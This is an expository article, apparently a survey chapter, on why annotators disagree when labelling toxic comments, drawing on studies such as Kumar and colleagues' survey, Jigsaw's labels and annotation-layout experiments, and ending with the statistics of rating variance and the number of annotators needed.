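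On Civil Comments, the strict rule raised unanimity from 71% to 82%, but the annotators called 96 of the 100 texts normal, which left almost no offensive comments to disagree about. On SBIC, where much of the hostility is implied, the strict labels matched the original ones for only 54% of the texts. Annotators can agree more when the instructions give them an easier question, such as whether a text contains a swear word, but their answers are then less useful for finding toxic comments.

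Experience doesn't remove the disagreement either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum in which pairs of its moderators had a kappa of 0.46 and disagreed on 29% of the removed posts. More detailed rules would probably help moderators agree on some of these cases, but they can't make readers react the same way, and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity depends on whether a comment is likely to make people leave. If some readers would leave and others would stay, annotators who answer honestly will disagree however clear the instructions are.

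## Why do annotators disagree?

Annotators disagree mainly because they make mistakes, their instructions are unclear, the comment has more than one reading, or they have different values. Most close votes seem to come from ambiguous comments and from annotators who differ on what counts as toxic. Detailed instructions can remove much of this disagreement from the labels without changing what readers think of the comments.

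The causes are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose one annotator calls "Did you even read the report, you clown?" toxic and another doesn't:

| Cause | What the second annotator might say | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | "I clicked the wrong button." | The answer changes when someone asks again |
| Unclear instructions | "I didn't know mild name-calling counted." | A more detailed rule brings the answers together |
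| Ambiguous comment | "I thought they were friends." | People describe different meanings |
| Different values | "Name-calling is part of a good argument." | The answer is stable and goes with the person's beliefs |

No single piece of evidence is conclusive, because people may also change their answers when a comment is ambiguous. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a similar list of causes by Sandri and colleagues (2023): sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the most common cause of disagreement about offensive language.

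### Reading the disputed comments

Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, looked for the causes by reading disputed comments one at a time. They had data science students, mostly from Eastern Europe, relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's Kaggle competition as insults, incitements to hate or violence, or neither. Most comments got five annotations. The researchers left out comments Jigsaw's annotators had put in the more severe categories, so borderline cases were common. The students' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.57.

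The researchers then examined 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not. In 46 of them, the answer depended on a subjective judgement, usually about whether a remark was an insult. Twelve contained an attack on something other than a person. In one, the commenter told a Wikipedia editor that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous", which a reader can take as an insult to the editor or as criticism of the edits. Only 11 comments had a clear answer (seven were toxic and four harmless). The two or three students who labelled each of these incorrectly had probably made a mistake.

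However, close votes underrepresent mistakes. If all five annotators shared the same opinion but each mislabeled one comment in ten, a single dissenter would be about four times as common as a three–two split. Mistakes therefore probably cause a larger share of all disagreements than these 60 comments suggest.

Mistakes and differing definitions were more prominent when the researchers compared the students' labels with Jigsaw's. Among the comments that the students had found neither toxic nor vulgar, 155 had a toxic label from Jigsaw. Of the 50 that the researchers reviewed, 14 seemed plainly harmless, eight were toxic only under a broader definition than the students' (for example, because they accused someone of lying), eight contained vulgar words that the students had failed to mark, and 26 were open to interpretation. Some comments fell into more than one of these groups.

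Unclear instructions can cause disagreement even when nobody's values are involved. The students also had to highlight the target of each toxic comment, and their agreement was no better than chance (an alpha of −0.05). Yet when the researchers checked 30 highlights that three students had made and two hadn't, 29 marked a real target. The target often appeared several times in a comment, and one more sentence in the instructions could have settled which mention to mark. Some students marked the first mention, and others marked the one closest to the insult.

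Answers can also differ without contradicting each other. In ToxiREX, Schouten and colleagues asked annotators to describe what a Reddit comment implied by answering a series of questions, such as whom it was about and whether it criticised their behaviour or their character. The researchers then studied disagreements on 47 English comments, each annotated by three experts. All three gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the experts corrected their mistakes and identified different answers that were correct at the same time, agreement was at least 72% for every question.

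One of these comments blamed President Erdoğan for making Turkey more Islamic and asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One expert wrote that Muslim Turks had been harmed, another that Erdoğan had behaved badly, and the third that his government had behaved badly. All three descriptions fit the comment. Most of the remaining disagreements also came from different readings that the experts considered valid.

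This analysis probably makes the experts look more united than they were. They reviewed their own answers after seeing each other's, so they may have been tempted to accept a colleague's reading. Their complete descriptions matched or were compatible for 43% of the comments. The experts had also already agreed that the 47 comments were toxic. Across the whole English test set, chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was only 0.35, and the study doesn't explain that disagreement.

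Another way to detect misreading is to ask annotators which words they based their answers on. In HateXplain, three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the posts that split annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap was above one half for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, and some of these pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.59) as for pairs who agreed (0.57).

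People who disagreed had therefore mostly noticed the same words, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators differ over where offence ends and hatred begins. Differences in their values could cause this, but a vague definition of hate speech would too, because each annotator would have to decide what counts as hatred.

### Who calls more comments toxic?

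If values cause disagreement, people with different lives should give different answers. The largest test is the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments and answered questions about themselves. The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic and estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report odds ratios. The odds are the chance that a person calls a comment toxic divided by the chance that they don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds for two groups. The last column below converts the ratios into percentages, assuming that the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic:

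| Annotators | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ | Not LGBTQ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
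| Have seen toxic content online | Have not | 0.78 | 25% |

Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targeted empathise with other victims, while people who have only witnessed abuse get used to it. The survey can't confirm either explanation. Participants also reported these experiences after rating the comments, so the comments may have influenced what they remembered or regarded as toxic.

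The researchers deliberately chose many comments that people were likely to dispute, so the sample was not typical. Only 15% of the comments received the same rating from all five participants who rated them. When all five found a comment toxic, they chose the same set of categories, such as insult or threat, in just 0.4% of cases. People also differ over what should happen to toxic comments. About 30% of the participants didn't want any of the comments they rated removed from the internet, and a tenth of these participants had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

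Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found much smaller differences between groups. They recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five members of each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. The odds of calling a comment toxic were only 1.04 times as high in the LGBTQ pool as in the third pool, which would raise a 30% chance to 31%. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the third pool on toxicity, though its odds of labeling a comment as a threat were 1.4 times as high.

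The difference from the 1.64 in Kumar and colleagues' survey may be due to the comments, but recruitment probably matters too. Goyal and colleagues' annotators were all between 18 and 35. The recruiting company chose the people who scored highest on a set of test questions, with a minimum score of 75%. People whose idea of toxicity differed from the researchers' were therefore less likely to take part.

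Groups of annotators whose ratings differ little on average can still differ more on individual comments. For about 12% of the comments, the LGBTQ pool's average rating was at least one point away from the third pool's on the four-point scale, and the same was true of the African American pool. Neither pool was consistently stricter. Goyal and colleagues point out that 71% of these disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50% of the comments with equal averages. But two thirds of all the comments in the study mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above the overall rate.

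Chance could also explain many of these gaps. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings from two random groups of five people will differ by at least a point more than 10% of the time. The study had no second pool of annotators with the same identity, so it could not measure how often this happened.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compares labels from annotators in different countries, then shuffles the annotators into random groups 100,000 times. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower than the average agreement between random groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Labels still matched across countries for 79% of posts on average.

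Outsiders may rate a comment as more or less toxic than members of the targeted group do, depending on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated comments aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but comments aimed at Asians as less toxic than Asians did. Replacing outsiders with members of the targeted group would therefore raise the share of toxic votes for some comments and lower it for others.

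### Beliefs about racism, free speech and swearing

Beliefs may explain why people in the same group disagree. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing without an insult to any group. The participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs. These are some of the correlations between people's beliefs and their average ratings (a dash means that the study reports no significant correlation):

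| Belief | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of racism or resentment of minorities | −0.57 | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | 0.25 |

The first belief accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Race mattered less. Black participants rated these posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' offensiveness ratings for posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

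Conservative participants were more lenient towards the anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, which is good evidence that annotators' values affect their ratings. If conservatives were just stricter or more lenient in general, or used the rating scale differently, their ratings would have differed in the same direction for both. This may also explain why Kumar and colleagues found no difference between conservatives and liberals over a broad mixture of comments, where the two effects could cancel out.

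The researchers had chosen the 15 posts to bring out such differences. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people rating each post, and the associations were weaker. For anti-Black posts, the coefficient linking racist beliefs to ratings of racism was −0.19. Some of the drop is expected, because the second study measured each belief with a single question and analysed individual ratings, which are noisier than averages.

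### How much do these differences explain?

Knowing who the annotators are explains only a small part of their disagreement. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets that record annotators' characteristics. They estimated how much of the variation in ratings goes with these characteristics and how much with the text. Their results for four of the datasets are in the first three columns of figures. The last column leaves out the variation between texts, because disagreement is about the same text:

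| Dataset | Annotator's characteristics | Text | Neither | Characteristics as a share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Sap and colleagues' second study | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| SBIC | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% | 11% |
| POPQUORN (offensive Reddit comments) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |

The figures for the first two datasets take into account some of the annotators' attitudes as well as characteristics such as age and gender. By comparison, Hu and Collier could explain 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in 2012 using similar information. Most of the disagreement about toxicity must therefore come from something else, such as mistakes, different interpretations of the comments, or unrecorded beliefs and experiences.

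These percentages understate the role of values, because the calculation assumes that a characteristic shifts a person's ratings by the same amount for every text. Someone who is lenient about racism and strict about swearing may look average. *Who and What?* (2026) allowed the effects to depend on the text. In POPQUORN, it found no reliable effect of any annotator characteristic on its own, but found two combined effects, one of which involved the annotator's age and the number of hateful words in the comment.

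Results for gender and ethnicity also depend on the method. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), women at first seemed slightly more likely than men to give a positive label, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for variation between tweets and between individual annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) focused on comments that split annotators into opposing groups and found that gender and ethnicity both consistently explained part of the split. Both results can be right if group differences matter for a few divisive comments but hardly at all for the rest.

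A group's average is a poor guide to its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a model on the ratings of 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' participants to predict each person's answers. Adding people's gender, age, education or sexuality did not significantly improve the predictions, and made no more difference than assigning people to random groups. The model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so knowing their group added little. A site that recruits one gay annotator, for example, can't assume that this person's ratings represent those of gay readers in general.

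### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Whether a disagreement is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Descriptive annotation asks for people's own views, like a survey. Prescriptive annotation trains people to apply one rule, whether or not they agree with it:

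| | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" |
| Useful for | Finding out how readers react and which comments divide them | Training a classifier to enforce a site's policy |
| Disagreement means | Opinions differ, or someone slipped | Someone misapplied the rule, or the rule has a gap |
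| Main requirement | Many annotators who represent the readers | Detailed guidelines and trained annotators |

One experiment tested how instructions affect agreement by dividing 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. The first group gave its own views and had a kappa of 0.20, with an average agreement between two annotators of 74%. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.78 and an average agreement of 94%. The third got the same question as the second but only a short definition of hate speech, and had a kappa of 0.15 and an average agreement of 73%.

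The third group's result helps explain why definitions have raised agreement so little in other studies. A short definition doesn't settle most borderline cases, and annotators seem to decide those according to their own views. The first and third groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, which supports this explanation. Unclear instructions and different values are therefore hard to separate as causes of disagreement, because annotators' values have the most influence in cases the instructions don't cover.

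High agreement doesn't make labels based on written guidelines right for every purpose. If the guidelines say that a certain joke isn't hateful, 20 annotators can all label it "not hateful" even though half of them find it hateful. Those labels are suitable for training a model to enforce the policy, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how many people the joke offends. Written guidelines have the advantage that users can read the rules and object to them.

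Each approach also has practical limits. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of opinions takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per comment, while most datasets have only a few. Guidelines can't cover every case, and they take time to learn (Facebook's ran to 300 pages in 2021). *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline they applied, and recommends that they do. When two annotators disagree about a comment, the guidelines may conflict if they cited different ones, or the wording may be too vague if they cited the same one.

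What counts as a mistake depends on whether annotators are asked for their own opinions (the descriptive approach) or told to apply definitions. Annotators who give their opinions can only make slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Pachinger and colleagues call their study descriptive, yet they gave the students definitions and judged some answers to be clearly wrong. Those judgements make sense only if the students were supposed to apply the definitions.

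### Jigsaw's mixture

Jigsaw's labels mix the two approaches. Vote shares record disagreement as information about readers, as a survey does. But Jigsaw's annotators first had to pass a test with correct answers, which screens out some of the people who disagree. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were. A vote share of 0.6 therefore doesn't measure the opinion of any known population. It also doesn't show that 60% of trained annotators found a violation of a detailed rule, because the instructions left much to personal judgement.

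Annotators can also disagree because defining a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion" requires them to predict how others will react. An annotator who isn't bothered by the clown remark might still call it toxic because other readers would leave, while another might consider only their own reaction. The vote share combines both kinds of answers.

The instructions were also looser than the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. The instructions required only one of the two. Suppose ten annotators all find "What a silly article" mildly rude but think nobody would leave because of it. Its vote share should be 1 under the instructions but 0 under the public definition. The instructions could also count a polite comment that gives away the ending of a film as toxic, because it might make readers leave.

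If five of the ten annotators followed the instructions literally and the other five required both conditions, the vote share for "What a silly article" would be 0.5. A classifier trained on that label would learn to predict an even split among readers, even though all ten annotators had reacted to the comment in the same way.

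## Why is the degree of toxicity harder to label than its presence?

Annotators who agree that a comment is toxic often disagree about how toxic it is. For yes-or-no labels, they need to agree on only one boundary, between harmless and toxic comments. A five-point rating scale has four boundaries, and there is no unit of toxicity to define them. Ratings also require more annotators than yes-or-no labels, and many researchers who collect them later lose most of the detail by merging or averaging them.

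In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, five annotators rated each comment on a five-grade scale, and they hardly ever all chose the same grade unless they all found the comment harmless. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of the comments, and 28% of those were unanimous. These unanimous "not at all toxic" ratings covered 14.8% of the whole collection, while all five annotators agreed on 15% in total.

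Raters agree more easily at the bottom of the scale, because someone who sees no toxicity has only one answer to give, however friendly the comment is. The survey also included a disproportionate number of disputed comments, so agreement on ordinary ones would be higher.

### Where does "very toxic" begin?

Suppose two annotators see exactly the same severity in three comments, on an imaginary scale from 0 to 10. Both call anything above 2 toxic, but the first keeps "very toxic" for comments above 8 and the second uses it for anything above 5:

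| Comment | Severity both see | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that helped." | 0 | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| "Did you even read the report, you clown?" | 4 | Toxic | Toxic |
| "People like you should be driven out of town." | 7 | Toxic | Very toxic |

Their yes-or-no labels match every time. Their grades differ for the last comment, although they don't disagree about the comment itself.

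*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) treats a rating as the result of two steps. An annotator first perceives a level of severity, which may differ from what others perceive, and then turns it into a rating. Researchers see only the rating. Some annotators use only the two ends of a scale and others mostly use a few favourite grades, so a 3 can mean different levels of severity from different people.

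Mishra and colleagues compared groups' ratings with an outside reference to test whether harmful items generally get higher grades than harmless ones, and whether each step up the scale makes an item more likely to be harmful. In a collection of AI-generated images, groups of East Asian and Latinx annotators did about as well as other groups on the first test but worst on the second. Among East Asian annotators as a whole, going from grade 1 to grade 3 didn't consistently raise the share of images that trained experts considered unsafe, so the middle grades added little information about how likely an image was to be harmful.

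On Kumar and colleagues' comments, each group's grades were compared with the ratings of everyone outside the group. By this measure, higher grades were a weaker sign of severity when they came from religious annotators or LGBTQ annotators. A group that sees severity differently from the majority will do badly on this test even if it uses the scale perfectly, so the result doesn't show that these annotators graded carelessly.

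People can agree fairly well on grades in favourable conditions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate the toxicity of each sentence from 1 to 7. Agreement (alpha) was 0.68, well above the 0.45 for Wulczyn and colleagues' yes-or-no labels. But a language model was asked to write the sentences at different levels of toxicity, and this variety raises alpha. Alpha was higher still, at 0.86, when ten annotators per sentence rated how positive or negative similar sentences were, so toxicity was still harder to grade.

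### Several qualities, one number

"You stupid, useless idiot" is ruder than "I know which train you take home", but the second is more threatening. How much harm either does depends on who receives it. An annotator who has to give each comment a single grade must weigh rudeness against threat, and there is no agreed way to do that.

One solution is to ask about each quality separately. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has ten questions per comment on matters such as respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanisation and violence. A comment can then score high for insult and low for violence. Anyone who wants a single figure still has to decide how to combine the answers.

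When people give only one grade, it may partly reflect how many kinds of toxicity they noticed. Kumar and colleagues report how often comments at each grade fell into five categories:

| Category | Slightly toxic | Extremely toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 76% | 89% |
| Profanity | 59% | 78% |
| Identity attack | 57% | 85% |
| Threat | 30% | 59% |
| Sexual harassment | 18% | 39% |

The columns add up to 240% and 350%, so slightly toxic comments fell into 2.4 categories on average and extremely toxic ones into 3.5, although a short, plain death threat fits only one category.

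Annotators' views on moderation can also affect their ratings. *Who and What?* found that annotators gave higher toxicity ratings to comments they wanted removed and lower ratings to comments they were fine with seeing. This may be because people want the most toxic comments removed, or because someone who opposes removal on principle gives the same insult a milder rating. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

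According to Yue and Vance, Jigsaw's instructions separate "toxic" from "very toxic" partly by whether a comment is somewhat likely or very likely to make someone leave the discussion. That likelihood can differ from how much harm the comment does. A long stream of crude abuse might drive nearly everyone out, while a quiet threat might drive out only the person it targets, even if the threat does more harm.

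Even if everyone graded the same quality, the steps between grades might be unequal. Ratings are ordered answers, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics in research about how people use computers, points out that such answers don't show how far apart the grades are. Numbering the grades 0 to 4 makes the steps look equal, but suppose the true severities are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. A comment rated 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and one rated 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 both average 2 on the scale, but their true severities average 2 and 4.4. With another spacing, the second comment could be milder than the first, and we can't tell from the ratings which spacing is right.

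### Order and layout

Annotators may also change their standards as they work. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) warns that after seeing several highly offensive comments, an annotator may no longer find a moderately offensive one offensive. The paper cites earlier research for this and did not test it, but gives it as one reason for having people compare comments instead of rating them.

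This kind of drift would distort grades more than yes-or-no labels. If a run of threats makes an annotator half a point more lenient, their later grades will be too low on average, but their yes-or-no labels will change only for borderline comments. Showing each annotator the comments in a different random order turns the drift into noise, which averages out over many annotators. If they all see the same order, they will all be too lenient on the same comments, and adding annotators won't help.

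The best experiment on order and layout used yes-or-no labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets from the Davidson collection as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They assigned people at random to five versions of the task, with the same tweets and definitions in each:

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
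|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensiveness first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensiveness | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensiveness, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single-screen layout produced the lowest share of both labels, perhaps because annotators feel they have finished the question once they tick one box. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks.

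In the last two layouts, people applied a label less often when they were asked about it second. The share of offensive labels was 54.4% when that question came second and 59.0% when it came first. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as the reason. Desensitisation would have the same effect, since people had already read all their tweets once by the second round. The experiment varied the order of the questions but not the order of the tweets, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

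The size of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier study by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues cite, the share labeled as hate speech was 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In Kern and colleagues' own experiment, with two screens per tweet, the shares were 29.6% and 28.2%. Grades are probably no steadier than these labels, because a small change in the task can move four boundaries instead of one.

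The numbers printed on a scale also affect the ratings people give. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes a survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991) in which the wording at both ends of a scale stayed the same but the numbers ran either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5. People chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers, apparently because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of the quality and not just its absence. Toxicity has no obvious opposite (a harmless comment needn't be kind), so a scale with negative numbers is a particularly bad fit.

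Language models also have trouble grading toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate it from −3 to 3 and converted the ratings to the 1-to-7 scale that people had used. The models' ratings were too high by an average of 0.31 points. They think the models used 0 for "neutral", but a 0 converts to a 4, so a harmless sentence is graded halfway up the scale. Jo and colleagues had five models rate 5,000 comments from Civil Comments on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers, moved between 29% and 40% of the toxicity ratings into a different third of the scale, compared with 8% to 10% of ratings for sentiment in film reviews and 13% to 15% for political leaning in news sentences.

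In Jo and colleagues' tests, a detailed list of criteria made almost no difference to the stability of ratings between scales. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, longer prompts that described the grades and included rated examples brought the models' ratings closer to people's and reduced the error on the −3 to 3 scale. These results are compatible because the second mainly concerns accuracy rather than stability. They suggest that a few graded examples might help more than another paragraph of definitions.

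These models are not a good guide to how people label, though. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The shares of tweets labelled as hate speech and as offensive language had standard deviations of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points across the versions, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points for the human annotators across the five layouts above. The comparison is loose because the models and the annotators had different versions of the task, but the models seem to be more sensitive to its design.

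### How datasets lose the degrees

Severely toxic comments are rare even in datasets with many toxic comments. Only 8% of the comments in Kumar and colleagues' dataset had a median rating of "very toxic" or "extremely toxic", and 1% were "extremely toxic". An ordinary site would have far fewer. If 0.9% of comments are attacks, as on Wikipedia, and one attack in twenty is severe, a random sample of 10,000 comments would contain four or five severe ones. Annotators therefore get little practice rating severe comments, and models have almost no examples to learn from.

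Researchers often respond by merging the top grades, as in the main toxicity value of Civil Comments. Xenos and colleagues relabelled some of these comments, again offering "toxic" and "very toxic" as separate answers, and then combined the two "to simplify the problem". Pavlopoulos and colleagues averaged the annotators' scores for each Wikipedia comment and rounded the result to toxic or non-toxic. Kumar and colleagues also reduced their five grades to two when they compared groups of annotators.

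Here is what happens to four invented comments with ten votes each:

| Votes | Vote share | Majority label | Share of "very toxic" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "toxic" | 1.0 | Toxic | 0 |
| 10 "very toxic" | 1.0 | Toxic | 1.0 |
| 6 "toxic", 4 "not toxic" | 0.6 | Toxic | 0 |
| 6 "very toxic", 4 "not toxic" | 0.6 | Toxic | 0.6 |

All four comments get the same majority label. The vote share separates the unanimous comments from the disputed ones, but it doesn't distinguish the mild comment from the severe one in either pair. It is also coarse, as Hada and colleagues point out about Wulczyn and colleagues' labels. With ten annotators, it can take only eleven values.

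The last column records degree. Civil Comments has a separate "severe toxicity" value, which appears to be this share of "very toxic" votes. It too estimates how many readers would place a comment above a threshold, not how far above it the comment is. The estimate is also very rough, because most of these labels rest on only four votes. If one reader in five finds a comment very toxic, the chance that none of four annotators does is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the comment then gets a severe toxicity value of 0, the same as a harmless comment. In another 41% of cases, exactly one annotator chooses "very toxic" and the value is 0.25. The remaining 18% of such comments get 0.5 or more. With ten votes, 11% would still get a 0.

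Turning the answers into numbers and averaging them keeps more of the information but adds assumptions. Goyal and colleagues coded "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1, which treats "unsure" as a degree of toxicity halfway between "toxic" and "not toxic". A comment therefore averages 0 if every annotator is unsure, if half call it toxic and half not toxic, or if a third call it very toxic and the rest not toxic. The coding also makes the step from "not toxic" to "toxic" twice as large as the step from "toxic" to "very toxic", and nothing in the annotators' answers justifies that difference.

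### How many annotators does a grade need?

An average doesn't show how spread out the ratings are. Suppose five annotators rate one comment 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and another 0, 0, 2, 4, 4. Both comments average 2, "moderately toxic", but only one annotator gave the second comment that grade. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances of the ratings from their average, divided by the number of ratings minus one. The variance is 0 for the first comment and (4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4 for the second.

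In Kumar and colleagues' data, people's ratings of nearly every comment differed somewhat. The median variance was 0.8, or 1.3 among comments with a median rating of at least "slightly toxic", and 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3 or more. Only 0.03% reached 4.8, the highest possible variance for five ratings between 0 and 4, which occurs when two people choose one end of the scale and three choose the other.

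The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and a value of about 1 is typical for toxic comments in this data. It determines how far the average of a few ratings is likely to be from the average of all readers. With n annotators, the standard error is

standard error = standard deviation / √n

If five annotators rate a comment and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average rating is 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.9 points in either direction, so it covers almost half of a scale that runs from 0 to 4.

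Suppose a moderator wants to see the worse of two comments first, and their true averages are 2.0 and 2.5. With five ratings each, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 × √2, or 0.63, so the ratings will put the comments in the wrong order about 21% of the time. For an observed gap of half a point to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, each comment would need about 31 annotators.

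Vote shares are also imprecise. If readers are evenly split, the standard error with ten votes is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.16, so two equally controversial comments could easily get shares of 0.5 and 0.7. This partly explains why the vote shares of two groups of ten annotators had a rank correlation of only 0.71 in Wulczyn and colleagues' study. That correlation isn't comparable with an AUC.

When most readers agree about a comment, labeling whether it is toxic takes far fewer people than grading how toxic it is. If 90% of readers find a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will call it toxic 99% of the time. A yes-or-no label is no more reliable than a grade when a comment divides readers evenly, but most comments don't. Even comments that everyone considers toxic need dozens of ratings to be ranked finely by degree.

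Kumar and colleagues chose five annotators after a pilot study in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They measured how many ratings it took for the share of people who found a comment at least moderately toxic to come within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments, and five were enough for 78%. The test is generous because the final value included those same five ratings. It also covered only a yes-or-no question, so it doesn't show that five people are enough to determine how toxic a comment is.

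### Predicting which grades will be disputed

If the text of a comment revealed how much people would disagree about it, researchers could save their annotators for the disputed comments. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested this on three datasets. They turned each text into a list of numbers with a small, ready-made language model and trained neural networks on half of the texts to predict the variance of the ratings. One network predicted the variance directly. Others predicted what share of annotators would choose each grade, from which the variance follows. For comparison, another network learned only from ratings merged into two classes, high and low. These are the rank correlations between the predicted and the actual variance:

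| Dataset | Grades | Texts | Ratings per text | Trained on grades | Trained on two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC, offensiveness | 3 | 35,800 | about 4 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.34 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 3 | 5,990 | about 11 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.44 |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | 5 | 106,000 | 5 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.29 |

The correlations are modest, and lowest for toxicity rated on five grades. For those ratings, the best predictions of variance had a mean squared error of about 1, so they were typically off by about 1, while the median variance is 0.8. Zhang and Çöltekin call the accuracy reasonable, but an error that large makes the predictions of little use for any single comment.

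When the networks predicted only whether a comment's annotators would differ at all, their F1 score on the toxicity data was 0.92. This is no better than predicting disagreement every time. The ratings varied for about 85% of these comments, so always predicting disagreement would give a precision of about 0.85 and a recall of 1, which also makes an F1 score of 0.92.

The low correlations may be partly due to the small number of ratings per text rather than the networks. The variance of five ratings is a poor estimate of how much readers in general disagree. If ratings followed a bell curve, the estimate's standard error would be about 70% of the true variance, compared with 45% for eleven ratings. No model can predict this random error. A smaller error may explain why the correlations were highest for the hate speech data, which had the most ratings per text, although that dataset also differs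 in other ways.

Variance doesn't distinguish a general spread of opinion from two opposing camps, so Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an opposition index. It uses the shares of annotators who chose low, middle and high grades:

opposition index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

On the five-point scale, ratings of 0 and 1 count as low, 2 as middle, and 3 and 4 as high. For the ratings 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, the shares of low, middle and high ratings are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.64. If all five ratings are 2, the index is 0. The maximum of 1 requires an even split between low and high ratings. Five ratings can't be split evenly, so the highest index they can produce is 0.8.

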